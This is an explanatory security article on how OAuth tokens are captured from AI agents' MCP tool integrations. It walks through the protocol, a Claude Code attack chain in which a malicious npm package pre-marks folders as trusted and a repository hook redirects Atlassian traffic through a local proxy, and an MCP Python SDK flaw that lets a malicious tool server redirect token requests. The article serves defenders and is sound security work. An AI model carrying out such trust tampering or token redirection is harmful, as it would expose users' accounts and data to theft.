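# Token capture through OAuth-backed tool integrations in AI agents

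## How an agent obtains, uses and refreshes an access token

Token capture is the theft of the tokens that an AI agent sends to outside services such as Jira or GitHub to get access. An agent is an AI application that carries out tasks by calling other software. A token is a string of characters that the agent uses in place of the user's password. The agent usually gets tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user allows one application to access an account in another. Many tokens expire within an hour, and the agent fetches new ones without asking the user again. An attacker who gets between the agent and either the service or the server that issues tokens can collect each new token.

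### The protocol and the four roles

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. The application that the user runs contains the client, which requests, stores and presents tokens. The client connects to a tool server (called an MCP server in the protocol), which offers the agent operations such as searching tickets or reading a file.

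A tool server can run as a program on the user's own machine, where it takes its credentials from the local environment, or as a web service elsewhere. OAuth matters for the web services. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233 offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth. The first version of MCP did not require authentication. The March 2025 revision added OAuth, and the 28 July 2026 revision tightened several of its checks.

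*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth replaced. Users who wanted one application to reach their data in another had to give it their password. The application stored the password, and users could revoke its access only by changing the password. Under OAuth, the application instead gets its own token, which has a limited lifetime and a limited scope (a stated set of permissions). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor on which MCP builds, keeps the four roles from the 2012 version. The resource owner is the user whose data is being accessed. The client is the application that acts for that user. The resource server, which in MCP is the tool server, holds the data and accepts access tokens. The authorization server authenticates the user and issues the tokens, and a different company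 may well run it.

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant for the open tickets in a company issue tracker. The assistant is the client. A tool server at tools.example provides the tracker's tools, and an authorization server at login.example issues access tokens that last 60 minutes. The assistant has never contacted either server.

### From the first request to the first tool call

The assistant first sends its request to tools.example without a token, which is normal under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules. The tool server refuses with the HTTP status code 401, "Unauthorized". A header in the refusal can give the address of a small file called the protected resource metadata. If it doesn't, the assistant looks for the file at standard locations on the same server.

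Jones, Hunt and Parecki, in *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata*, define the format. For the issue tracker the file might read:

```
{
  "resource": "https://tools.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["tickets:read"]
}
```

The client learns from the second line where to get a token. It then fetches a second file, the authorization server metadata, from login.example. The *Authorization Server Discovery* rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specify where the client must look for this file. The file contains the addresses of the authorization endpoint, where the client will send the user's browser, and the token endpoint, where the client will send its own requests. The client also needs an identifier that login.example will accept. It may have one by prior arrangement, register on the spot, or use a web address where login.example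 can read a description of the client. The web address is now the preferred method in MCP.

Before it opens the browser, the client prepares a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. From the verifier it computes a code challenge:

code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so anyone with the verifier can compute the challenge, but nobody can feasibly compute the verifier from the challenge. BASE64URL only writes the hash in characters that are safe in a web address.

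The client then opens the browser at a login.example address that includes the challenge and the name of the tool server for which it wants a token. The user signs in and approves the request on the authorization server's page, so the assistant never handles the password. Login.example stores the challenge and sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential that the assistant can exchange once for tokens. Hardt and colleagues recommend that a code last ten minutes at most.

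In the token request, the client sends the code and the verifier directly to the token endpoint. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it stored. If they match, whoever is redeeming the code also started the flow. An attacker who intercepted the code as it passed through the browser doesn't have the verifier, so they can't exchange the code for a token.

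PKCE does not protect against a party that receives the token request in place of login.example, because that request contains both the code and the verifier.

The reply to a valid token request contains an access token, its type ("Bearer"), its lifetime in seconds (3600 in the example) and, optionally, a refresh token. The assistant can then repeat its original request to tools.example with the access token in a header. The tool server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server and, if so, returns the tickets. MCP requires the client to attach the token to every later request as well, so a job of two hundred tool calls sends an access token across the network two hundred times.

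### The refresh request

After 60 minutes, tools.example rejects the access token with another 401. If the client has a refresh token, it can send it to the token endpoint and get a new access token back. Otherwise, it has to send the user through the browser again. Arcade.dev, a company that builds tool connections for agents, says access tokens usually last 15 minutes to an hour and calls signing in again that often "miserable" for the user.

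| Message | Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request to login.example | grant_type | The fixed value "refresh_token" |
| | refresh_token | The refresh token that the client holds |
| | client_id | The client's identifier, which is not a secret |
| | resource | https://tools.example |
| | scope (optional) | The permissions already granted, or fewer |
| Reply from login.example | access_token | A new access token |
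| | token_type | Bearer |
| | expires_in | 3600 |
| | refresh_token (optional) | A new refresh token, which replaces the old one |

The request contains no password or authorization code, and it doesn't use PKCE or open a browser window. A client with its own credentials, such as a secret it shares with the authorization server, must include them, but a desktop assistant generally has none.

The authorization server determines how long an agent can keep refreshing its access token. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that extends the refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. An agent that works every day would never reach that limit. If access tokens last 60 minutes, an agent that runs continuously for a week uses about 168 of them, and the user has approved only the first.

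In *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, a proposal that MCP's maintainers accepted, Dawson (2026) reported that major clients including Cursor, Claude and VS Code were not explicitly asking for refresh tokens because they could not tell whether a given authorization server expected the request. The July 2026 rules describe how to ask but let the authorization server decide whether to issue one. Dawson also advised tool servers not to mention refresh tokens in their metadata, because these tokens concern only the client and the authorization server.

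Access tokens go to tools.example, while refresh tokens go to the token endpoint at login.example and, in the words of both OAuth specifications, "are never sent to resource servers". Which tokens an attacker can collect therefore depends on which of these paths the attacker has reached.

### Three positions for capture

An attacker in front of the tool server receives the client's requests before tools.example does and reads the access token in each one. If the attacker forwards the requests and returns the answers, the tickets still arrive and the user sees nothing odd. HTTPS does not prevent this when the client has the attacker's address instead of the real one, because it encrypts web traffic only between the client and the server it connects to, which in this case belongs to the attacker.

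From this position the attacker never sees a refresh token, but does not need one while the position lasts, because the client refreshes the access token and sends the new one with its next tool call. Access ends soon after the attacker loses the position, when the last captured token expires. If tokens last one hour and a defender restores the correct address at 14:00, the last captured token stops working by 15:00.

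*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes two related attacks. In one, an attacker sets up a counterfeit resource server and tricks a client into sending it access tokens that are valid elsewhere. In the other, the attacker breaks into a genuine resource server and gains anything from access to its log files to full control of the machine. In both, the attacker can read access tokens sent by legitimate clients.

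An attacker who impersonates the token endpoint receives authorization codes with their verifiers, and later the refresh tokens. If the attacker forwards each request to login.example and relays the reply, they also see every new access token and any new refresh token. After the defender restores the correct endpoint address, the attacker may still hold a refresh token that can produce access tokens, even a week later, until it expires, the authorization server revokes it, or refresh-token rotation exposes its reuse.

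The third position is custody of stored tokens. A company that connects its customers' accounts to one another has to store tokens for those accounts, often including refresh tokens. A thief who gets into the store can take them all at once without intercepting anything, even if the customer's own client and network are secure.

Tool servers often hold tokens for other services. MCP forbids a tool server to forward the client's token to another service, so if the server at tools.example needs data from another company's issue tracker, it must act as an OAuth client there and obtain a separate token. A break-in at a tool server can therefore yield tokens for services the user's assistant never contacts directly. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested (68%) acted as OAuth clients to other services. They tested only the servers on which they could complete a full sign-in,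 out of 2,428 that used OAuth, so the overall share may differ.

### From the tool server's path to the token endpoint

Discovery connects the first two positions, even though tools.example and login.example are different machines and possibly different companies. The client learned about login.example from a file that tools.example supplied, so an attacker in front of tools.example can put another authorization server in that file's list. A client that accepts the substitute will also get the token endpoint's address from it.

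Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide lists the addresses that a malicious tool server could control during discovery: the location of the resource metadata, the authorization servers listed there, and the token endpoint and other addresses in the authorization server's metadata. The guide describes how an attacker could use these addresses to make the client send requests to machines inside a private network, but they also determine where the client sends its authorization codes and refresh tokens.

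The attacker also does not have to be in place at the first sign-in. Jones and colleagues allow a resource server to issue a new 401 challenge at any time, for any reason, and they advise the client to fetch the metadata again when that happens. They intend this to let a service change its authorization server without coordinating with every client, but an attacker who arrives months later can use the same mechanism.

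Their specification assumes that the client can determine which authorization server is appropriate, but does not say how. They warn that if the client uses the wrong one, an attacker may be able to act as a proxy to the real authorization server without the client or that server detecting it. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, an individual proposal to the IETF, argue that a client which discovers servers at run time has no reliable way to determine the right one. The tool server could sign its metadata, but the client would then need to know in advance whose signatures to accept, which defeats the purpose of discovering servers at run time. An authorization server could publish a list of the tool servers it serves, but they think this becomes unworkable for large services with many addresses.

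An attacker in the first position can reach the second, but this is far from automatic. A new authorization server normally means a new sign-in, and an attentive user may notice an unfamiliar address in the browser. MCP also requires clients to keep tokens separately for each authorization server, so a compliant client will not send a refresh token from login.example to a new server. The attacker would have to wait for the user to approve access again and collect the credentials that follow. Checks on the issuer, the URL that identifies an authorization server, make this harder still. How well these safeguards work in practice depends on the client's code.

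### Why possession is enough

The tokens in the example are bearer tokens, which Hardt and colleagues define as tokens that any party in possession can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The tool server requires no further proof. An attacker can therefore copy an access token from a log file or a relayed request and present it from a computer in another country, and tools.example will treat the request as the assistant's own. Token binding, for example through DPoP, changes this by tying the token to a key that the client holds.

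Copying a token also leaves the original intact, so the assistant keeps working and the user gets no signal that someone else has the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warn that requests with stolen tokens "appear legitimate to resource servers". Only the token's expiry, scope and audience (the one server that should accept it) then limit the thief. A token that lets its holder read tickets at tools.example for another 20 minutes is of limited use to a thief, but the theft of one that can edit every repository in a company is serious even if it expires just as soon.

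Whether a thief can use a stolen refresh token by itself depends on the client. A web application that authenticates to login.example with a secret or a private key must do so at each refresh, so the thief would also need that credential. Desktop assistants and command-line tools cannot reliably keep such a secret, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract it. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested dealt with clients of this kind. These clients' refresh requests contain only the refresh token and values that are public or easy to find, so a copied token works as well as the original unless the authorization server ties it to a key.

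### What agents add

All of these weaknesses existed before AI agents. The IETF guidance notes that clients for email, calendars and open banking also get their server's address from a user or an administrator at run time, and that counterfeit servers exploit this. Agents change how often this situation arises and how long it lasts.

An ordinary application might connect to one or two services that its developers chose, with addresses they set during development. An assistant may connect to a dozen tool servers that its user picked from the web. It then holds a dozen access tokens and perhaps as many refresh tokens, and it relies on a dozen metadata files from operators its developers know nothing about. Jones and colleagues wrote the discovery standard for clients with no prior knowledge of the resource server. Many authorization servers also accept clients they don't know in advance. Of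 the 2,428 OAuth-based tool servers that Zhou and colleagues counted, 1,118 (46%) advertised an address where an unknown client can register itself automatically.

Agents also work unattended for long periods. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that OAuth captures the user's consent once, but the agent may still be acting on it hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. The lack of supervision also helps a thief, because a person at a screen might wonder why a familiar service has suddenly become slow or why its address looks different. During an eight-hour overnight job, an agent refreshes its token about seven times, and nothing appears on a screen whether a refresh succeeds or fails.

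## A rewritten tool address in Claude Code (Mitiga, 2026)

In May 2026 the security company Mitiga showed how an attacker can intercept an agent's requests to a tool server by changing one address on a developer's machine. The target was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to Atlassian's tool server, which lets an agent work with Jira tickets and Confluence pages. *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) describes a malicious software package that changes the address Claude Code has stored for Atlassian. Claude Code then sends its requests, each with an access token, to a local proxy, a program on the developer's machine that the attacker controls. The proxy forwards the requests to Atlassian. The attack exploits no memory bug and needs no administrator rights, because the developer's account can edit all the files involved.

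### The five stages

The attack begins when a developer installs a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The package looks like a small utility, but it runs its own code during installation, which npm allows.

That code then changes Claude Code's record of which folders the user trusts. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a project folder when they first open it, and saves the answer. The malicious code saves a "yes" in advance for the places where developers commonly keep their projects.

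In the third stage, the developer downloads a repository into one of those folders. The repository contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, in this case at the start of a session. Because the folder is already trusted, Claude Code runs the hook without asking, and the hook replaces Atlassian's address with the proxy's. Elsewhere, Mitiga describes the installation code editing the server's entry too. The hook matters more for cleanup because it stays in the repository after the developer removes the package.

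In the fourth step, Claude Code reads the new address, connects to the proxy and sends its access token, which the proxy captures. The proxy passes the traffic on to Atlassian, so Atlassian receives valid requests and the developer gets the tickets.

The hook runs every time Claude Code starts, so if a developer corrects the address, the hook changes it back at the next start.

Mitiga says the attacker needs only one successful npm installation on a machine where Claude Code uses OAuth-backed tool servers. This slightly understates the requirements, because in the chain Mitiga describes, the developer must also download a repository that contains the hook.

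### What Mitiga captured

Mitiga published a screenshot of one intercepted request, sent by Claude Code at the start of a session and intended for Atlassian's tool server. The request's header contains a bearer token (blacked out in the screenshot), so an attacker in this position can read access tokens.

Mitiga's claims about refresh go further than this evidence, which includes neither a captured refresh request nor a captured refresh token. Mitiga writes that Claude Code keeps a refresh token in the same store as the access token, so one interception gives the attacker access for as long as refreshing works. It also writes that replacing the token after a suspected theft does not help while the hook is in place, because the attacker obtains the replacement through the proxy at the next refresh. (Mitiga calls this replacement "rotation", but it is not refresh-token rotation.)

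Refresh requests go to the token endpoint, so changing the tool server's address does not by itself redirect them. If the proxy passed on Atlassian's discovery files unaltered, Claude Code would have sent its refresh token directly to the real authorization server, and the proxy would have seen only the new access token in the next tool call. If the proxy altered those files, it might have received the refresh token as well. Mitiga does not say which happened.

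The attacker collects new access tokens in both cases, but only a stolen refresh token would remain useful long after the cleanup. A security team that cannot rule out the theft of a refresh token should revoke the whole grant.

### The checks that should have stopped it

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores OAuth sign-ins separately for each endpoint. A sign-in for Atlassian's address should therefore not have given Claude Code a token to send to the new local address, and the developer should have had to sign in again. The developer may have done so, since Mitiga describes the captured token as one "returned by the OAuth flow".

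An extra sign-in would not have alarmed many users that spring. According to MintMCP's dated release list, *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, Claude Code could lose refresh tokens when several tool servers refreshed at the same time. People with several remote servers had to sign in again every day until Anthropic fixed the fault on 8 May 2026, the day after Mitiga published.

Discovery should have presented a second obstacle to the attack. A tool server's protected resource metadata contains the server's address, and the standard by Jones and colleagues prohibits the client from using the metadata if that address differs from the one the client started from. Claude Code started from a local address, while Atlassian's metadata would have contained Atlassian's address. MintMCP warns server operators that clients compare these addresses as exact strings.

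Claude Code has used this file for discovery since release 2.1.85 of 26 March 2026. Mitiga says it found the issue on 23 March and ran broader tests on 1 April, but it does not name the release it tested, so some of its work may predate the check. When a server does not publish the file, Claude Code falls back to an older discovery method and has no resource address to compare.

A proxy could alter the file so that the addresses match. Claude Code would then ask for a token for the proxy's address, and the authorization server should refuse. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates this protection to the June 2025 revision of MCP, which required clients to tie each access token to a single tool server. Claude Code was sending the necessary field by April 2026. That month, *fix(mcp): accept MCP resource URL as valid OAuth audience* (saddlepaddle, 2026) reported that sign-ins from recent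 versions of Claude Code were failing at a service called Superset. Claude Code had asked for a token for the tool server's full address, but the authorization server rejected the request because its list had only the bare domain. An authorization server that strict would also have rejected the address of a local proxy, but one that ignores the field would have issued a token.

Mitiga does not explain why none of these checks stopped the chain, and the right fix depends on the cause. If Claude Code failed to compare the addresses, Anthropic has to fix the client. If Atlassian's authorization server issued a token for an address it did not recognise, fixing the client would only partly help, and other clients would have the same problem.

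### Four properties of the token

Mitiga gives four reasons why the token is valuable to an attacker: it is persistent, broadly scoped, weakly stored and hard to attribute.

The refresh token lets access persist across sessions. Claude Code saves the sign-in and renews the access token automatically, so a developer may not see a sign-in page for weeks.

The token carries every permission the user approved at sign-in, and Mitiga points out that the user does not approve each sensitive operation separately. A token the agent needs to read tickets may also let it edit Confluence pages. Claude Code made this problem worse at the time because it could request every permission the authorization server offered if nobody had specified a set. MintMCP dates the fix to 29 June 2026. A team can also pin a smaller set of permissions in Claude Code's configuration. Malicious code could edit that setting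 too, but the edit would not widen a token the authorization server had already issued.

Mitiga's statement about storage is partly wrong, at least for current versions. It says the token is in plain text in `~/.claude.json`, a settings file in the user's home folder, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* repeats this. Anthropic's *Authentication* page gives other locations:

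| System | Where Claude Code keeps credentials | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | The Keychain, or `~/.claude/.credentials.json` if the Keychain rejects the write | Encryption in the Keychain; file permissions otherwise |
| Linux | `~/.claude/.credentials.json` | File permissions that admit only the user's account |
| Windows | `.credentials.json` in the `.claude` folder of the user's profile | The access rules of the profile folder |

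SecretSpec is a tool for storing secrets, and its makers would like Claude Code to adopt it. Their *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, in a test on Linux, release 2.1.257 kept the access tokens for several tool servers unencrypted in `.credentials.json`. Mitiga is therefore right about plain text on Linux but names a different file. MintMCP lists a fix, dated 4 March 2026, for a bug that corrupted Keychain entries when users signed in to several OAuth servers, so Claude Code on macOS was already using the Keychain for these tokens before Mitiga's discovery. Mitiga does not name the operating system it used.

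Some tool servers take a fixed token that the user pastes into the server's settings. Claude Code saves those settings in `~/.claude.json` by default, so this kind of token does end up in the file.

The proxy works wherever the token is stored, because Claude Code takes the token out of storage to send it. Storage does matter for a simpler theft, in which malicious code running under a developer's account on Linux can read `.credentials.json`, including any refresh token in it, without setting up a proxy.

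Attribution is difficult because a service cannot distinguish a copied bearer token from the original. Mitiga adds that Claude Code's traffic leaves through Anthropic's network, so requests reach the service from an address it already trusts. Its example is an Atlassian audit log showing a valid user and an Anthropic address. Whether traffic takes that route depends on the set-up. Anthropic routes connections from its cloud sessions through its own proxy, but when Claude Code runs on a laptop and talks to a local proxy, Atlassian sees the address that proxy sends from. That could well be the developer's usual office or home address, which would look just as ordinary in the log.

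### One file controls addresses and trust

The attack relies on changing `~/.claude.json`, even without OAuth tokens in the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses this file to store the addresses of tool servers that users add for themselves and a record of the folders they trust. Users can edit the trust record by hand, a documented alternative to the trust dialog. The file therefore determines where the agent sends its tokens and whether it asks before running a project's commands. Any program running under the developer's account can normally change both settings.

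Teams can also share tool-server addresses in a project file called `.mcp.json`. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses those servers in an interactive session. However, if the developer's private settings for that project contain a server with the same name, Claude Code uses the private entry. A security team that reviews only the shared file could see the correct Atlassian address while the agent connects somewhere else. Claude Code does show a warning in its server list when one name has different addresses in different places.

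The security blogger felixbillieres found a related weakness in Claude Code's approval process. Claude Code recognizes an approved project server by its name and does not check whether the command behind the name has changed. He proposes storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved entry, and asking for approval again when the entry no longer matches. A similar check on addresses would make Mitiga's redirection visible to the user, but it would stop the attack only if the hash were stored where the malicious code could not rewrite it along with the address.

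### Vulnerability or expected behaviour

Mitiga reported the chain to Anthropic on 10 April 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 11 April and replied on 12 April that it was out of scope, meaning the company does not treat the issue as a vulnerability. Mitiga published its findings on 7 May.

Mitiga gives two versions of Anthropic's reasoning. In its timeline, the reason is that the user has to consent at the start and be aware of what that consent allows. Elsewhere, the reason is that the attacker must already be able to run code on the developer's machine, at which point "many things are possible". Mitiga calls the decision "defensible on those terms".

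There are good reasons for Anthropic's position. Code running as the developer can read the developer's files, change other programs' settings and, on Linux, copy the tokens from disk. No setting in `~/.claude.json` could protect the developer from code that can edit that setting.

Mitiga answers that the redirection gives the attacker more than an ordinary malicious package would. A typical package steals whatever it can reach during installation and then stops, so the thief loses access once the developer replaces the stolen tokens. In the attack Mitiga describes, the replacement tokens also pass through the proxy, and the integration keeps working for the developer. Mitiga sells monitoring for cloud services, which gives it a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism supports it.

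Mitiga compares its chain only with packages that stop after installation, which weakens its argument somewhat. Malicious code with the same access can also install a program that starts at every login and copies new tokens from disk. The redirection is less conspicuous than such a program because it sits in a file that few security teams monitor and uses a hook that Claude Code runs as part of its normal work.

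Anthropic has treated similar problems as vulnerabilities when the attack came from a repository alone. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious repository's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw. Check Point Research found that a project's configuration could make Claude Code run commands, and Anthropic improved the consent dialog after Check Point's first report. Unlike the attack Mitiga found, those Check Point found only required a developer to clone and open an untrusted repository, according to CSO Online (2026).

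Anthropic therefore seems to decide what to fix based on whether the user has consented. It fixes faults that let a repository act before the user agrees to trust it, but does not accept reports about what a trusted project does later. It also placed the name-only approval that felixbillieres found inside the trust boundary, although the equivalent flaw in Cursor, a competing coding tool, received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

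Mitiga's chain does not fit this line neatly. The repository's hook runs without asking the user, as in the flaws that Anthropic fixed, but only because another program has already answered the question about trusting the folder in the user's name. Anthropic's consent argument is hard to apply to that step because the developer never agreed to trust the folder. Its decision is better supported by the fact that the attacker was already running code on the machine.

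Others have disputed how much a user consents to by clicking the trust dialog. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a report on several coding agents, criticises Anthropic for removing the dialog's explicit warning that a project's tool-server file could run code. Adversa counts three patches in six months for problems with project settings and argues that Anthropic fixed each problem separately without reviewing the underlying design. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic gave Mitiga effectively the same answer it gave Adversa, that the user had already consented to what might follow.

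### Changes since the report

Anthropic has since tightened several related parts of Claude Code, but none of the known changes stops this attack. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026) describes a July release that stopped certain hooks from running in untrusted folders and made the trust dialog show the name of the repository the permission applies to. Neither change helps when malicious code has already marked the folder as trusted.

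A newer version of the component that connects Claude Code to tool servers adds two sign-in checks. It rejects an authorization response from an unexpected issuer, and it sends OAuth credentials only to a token endpoint that uses HTTPS or runs on the same machine. Both checks protect the path to the authorization server, but Mitiga's chain rewrites the address of the tool server. The token endpoint rule would in any case accept a local address.

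Companies can also restrict which tool-server addresses Claude Code may use, a form of endpoint pinning that addresses the cause more directly than the other changes do. Anthropic fixed several gaps in the enforcement of these restrictions in June 2026. None of the additions or changes listed in its changelog between 14 October and 10 November 2026 was aimed at Mitiga's attack chain. In late November, its documentation still showed the tool-server addresses and the trust record stored together in `~/.claude.json`.

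### Signs of a rewritten address

Mitiga advises companies to keep a list of approved tool-server addresses and to watch for any that aren't on it. Most of the other warning signs it lists can also have innocent explanations, so they are more useful in combination.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to `~/.claude.json` or a project's tool-server file | File monitoring on developers' machines | Claude Code edits the first file itself, for example when a user switches a server off |
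| A new or changed tool-server address | The configuration, compared with the approved list | A developer has added a new service |
| A local address for a service that runs elsewhere | The configuration and the programs running on the machine | A developer is testing a tool server or using a company proxy |
| Unusual OAuth refreshes | The authorization server's logs | Faults in older Claude Code releases |
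| A valid user and familiar network address, but unusual work | The service's audit log | The user has given the agent a new kind of task |

A changed address is the clearest of these signs. Atlassian's tool server runs on Atlassian's own machines, so if Claude Code has a local address stored for it, someone should be able to explain why. The audit log is harder to use because a Jira search for tickets that mention credentials may be routine for one developer and very odd for another, and the log entry looks the same for both.

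Monitoring has to include the developer's machine. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies access to Claude Code session transcripts, does not cover local hooks or configuration. A company that relied on the transcripts could read every ticket search the agent made and still miss that the tool's address had been changed.

After finding a rewritten address, a defender can revoke the existing tokens immediately, but the developer should not sign in again until the package and the hook are gone and the address is correct. Otherwise the new token may also pass through the proxy. Anthropic notes that deleting the tool server from Claude Code removes only the local copies of its tokens, and that the user must log out of the server first to revoke them, where the authorization server supports revocation. Without revocation, an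 attacker's copy may keep working.

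## A tool server that redirects the token request (MCP Python SDK, 2026)

In September 2026 the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK fixed a flaw that let a malicious tool server influence where a client sent its token request. Developers use this SDK (software development kit), a library of ready-made code, to build both clients and tool servers. A client built on an affected version could send an attacker its authorization code, its code verifier and its client secret, the password that identifies the application itself to the authorization server. The attacker could then exchange them for a valid access token.

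The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the maintainers' advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99. The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and is fixed in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The maintainers rate its severity at 7.5 out of 10 for clients that run without a user and 6.5 for clients where someone has to start the sign-in. As of 29 September, the flaw had no CVE number. The security company Cycode reported the flaw and obtained a valid access token in a test of the attack.

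An application is exposed if it uses the SDK's OAuth code to reach tool servers over the web, holds credentials for a genuine authorization server, and can connect to a tool server that its operator does not fully control. Many agents meet the last condition. The flaw does not affect tool servers built with the SDK, clients that connect only to programs on the same machine, or clients that attach tokens they obtained some other way.

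### A genuine sign-in page and a false token endpoint

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example now runs on a company's web server, where it can keep a client secret from login.example. A user adds a second tool server, notes.example, for taking notes. An attacker runs notes.example and wants the company's tickets at tools.example.

The assistant sends notes.example a request without a token and gets a 401, as it would from any protected tool server. It then looks for metadata. The attacker supplies metadata that lists the genuine authorization endpoint at login.example, where the browser will go, but the attacker's own token endpoint.

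| Step | Where it takes place | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The user signs in and approves the assistant | login.example | The genuine page at its usual address |
| Login.example returns an authorization code to the assistant | The user's browser | An ordinary return to the assistant |
| The assistant sends the code, the verifier and the client secret | The attacker's token endpoint | Nothing |
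| The attacker exchanges them for an access token | login.example | Nothing |

A user who checks the address in the browser will see the correct one. The only oddity is that a note-taking tool opens the issue tracker's sign-in page, but this is normal in a company that uses one sign-in for everything.

PKCE works as designed here but does not stop the attack. The assistant generated the verifier and sent login.example only its hash. When the attacker presents the code and the verifier, login.example hashes the verifier, finds that it matches the stored value, and issues the token. PKCE stops a thief who sees the code in the browser but lacks the verifier, whereas this client sends the attacker both in a single request. That request also contains the client secret, which is more useful to the attacker than the single-use code because it works until someone changes it.

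Login.example could still limit the damage by refusing to issue a token for notes.example, a tool server it does not serve. Without that check, it may issue a token that works at tools.example.

OAuth specialists call this kind of attack a mix-up. Duende Software (2026) describes the general form, in which the user starts a sign-in with the attacker's authorization server, the attacker redirects the browser to an honest one, and the client sends the honest server's authorization code to the attacker. Discovery in MCP makes the first step easy.

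### The missing comparison

A malicious tool server could redirect the token request either by sending the client to an authorization server at the attacker's own address or by supplying metadata that named login.example as the issuer but gave the attacker's token endpoint.

To guard against a false issuer, the OAuth standard for this metadata already required the issuer named in the file to be identical to the one for which the client fetched it. The 1.x versions of the SDK read the file without checking this. Zuplo, an API management company, examined version 1.29.0 on 31 July 2026 and found no issuer handling in its sign-in code.

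Version 2.0.0, released three days earlier, compared the two values, but only for tool servers that publish protected resource metadata. According to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's release notes, version 2.2.0 extended the check to the older discovery method, in which the client requests the authorization server metadata from the tool server's own address. Until then, an attacker operating a tool server could avoid the check by choosing not to publish protected resource metadata.

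### Were refresh tokens exposed?

The Hacker News lists the client secret, the code and the verifier as the exposed credentials. It does not mention refresh tokens, but the way OAuth works suggests they were also at risk.

An attacker who redeems the code at login.example receives the whole reply, including a refresh token if login.example issues one, even if the assistant never held that token. If login.example requires the client secret at each refresh, the attacker has that too.

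The attacker could also pass the reply back to the assistant so that the sign-in would appear to succeed. The assistant sends refresh requests to the token endpoint, and the only one it has for this connection is the attacker's. When the access token expired after 60 minutes, the assistant would send its refresh token to the attacker.

The risk to a refresh token from an earlier, legitimate sign-in is less clear. Suppose an attacker took over tools.example after months of normal operation and changed its metadata. Before 1.30.0, the 1.x versions did not store client registrations separately for each issuer, so a client could present the identifier and secret from login.example to whatever server the new metadata listed. The release notes do not mention old refresh tokens in this context. However, the maintainers advise anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server to revoke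 its tokens at the authorization server, which covers refresh tokens however they leaked.

### Clients with no user

Some clients, such as a nightly job that counts open tickets, act for an organisation and have no user to sign in. They use OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the client sends its identifier and secret to the token endpoint and gets back an access token without opening a browser.

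If a malicious tool server directs such a job to a false token endpoint, the job sends its secret there without needing anyone's approval. The attacker can then use the secret at login.example to obtain tokens with every permission the job has, which helps explain the higher severity score.

OAuth's 2012 standard advises authorization servers not to issue refresh tokens under this grant, since the client can always use its secret to request a new access token. The secret therefore serves as a refresh token, often with no expiry date, and the job sends the secret every time it needs a new access token.

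Instead of sending a secret, a client can sign a short statement, called an assertion, with a private key. The SDK's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, requires each assertion to contain the issuer of the authorization server that should accept it. Assertions signed by the SDK expire after 300 seconds by default. The key never leaves the client, so an attacker who captures an assertion gets much less than one who steals a secret.

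How much protection this gave depended on the false metadata. If it contained the attacker's own issuer, the client signed an assertion for the attacker's server, and login.example should have rejected it. If it contained login.example's issuer with the attacker's token endpoint, the client signed an assertion that login.example would accept and sent it to the attacker, who had five minutes to use it. Some clients instead send a ready-made assertion from a cloud provider. The SDK's helper for these returns the same assertion whatever the destination, so how useful it is to an attacker depends on the audience and lifetime the provider has set.

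### The fix and the issuer setting

In the fixed versions, the client determines the expected authorization server before it fetches the metadata, and rejects metadata with a different issuer. Version 1.30.0 also stores client registrations separately for each issuer. If a tool server later switches to another authorization server, the client registers again instead of sending its old identifier and secret.

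The same releases fixed a separate but related flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) describes how the SDK followed web redirects to any host and, for some kinds of redirect, resent the request body there. The OAuth code also followed redirects. The new versions essentially follow a redirect only if it stays on the same host.

Comparing issuers does not expose an attacker who uses their own issuer throughout, because the metadata then comes from the attacker's address and correctly contains the attacker's issuer. When a user signs in through a browser, login.example can return its own issuer along with the code, so the client can check that too. According to the SDK's guide, Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients*, the current version refuses a mismatch if the developer's code passes on the returned issuer unchanged. The release notes for 1.30.0 do not list this check.

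A nightly job gets no such response from a browser. It has only the tool server's word for where to send its secret, so the developer has to tell the SDK which authorization server issued the credentials:

```
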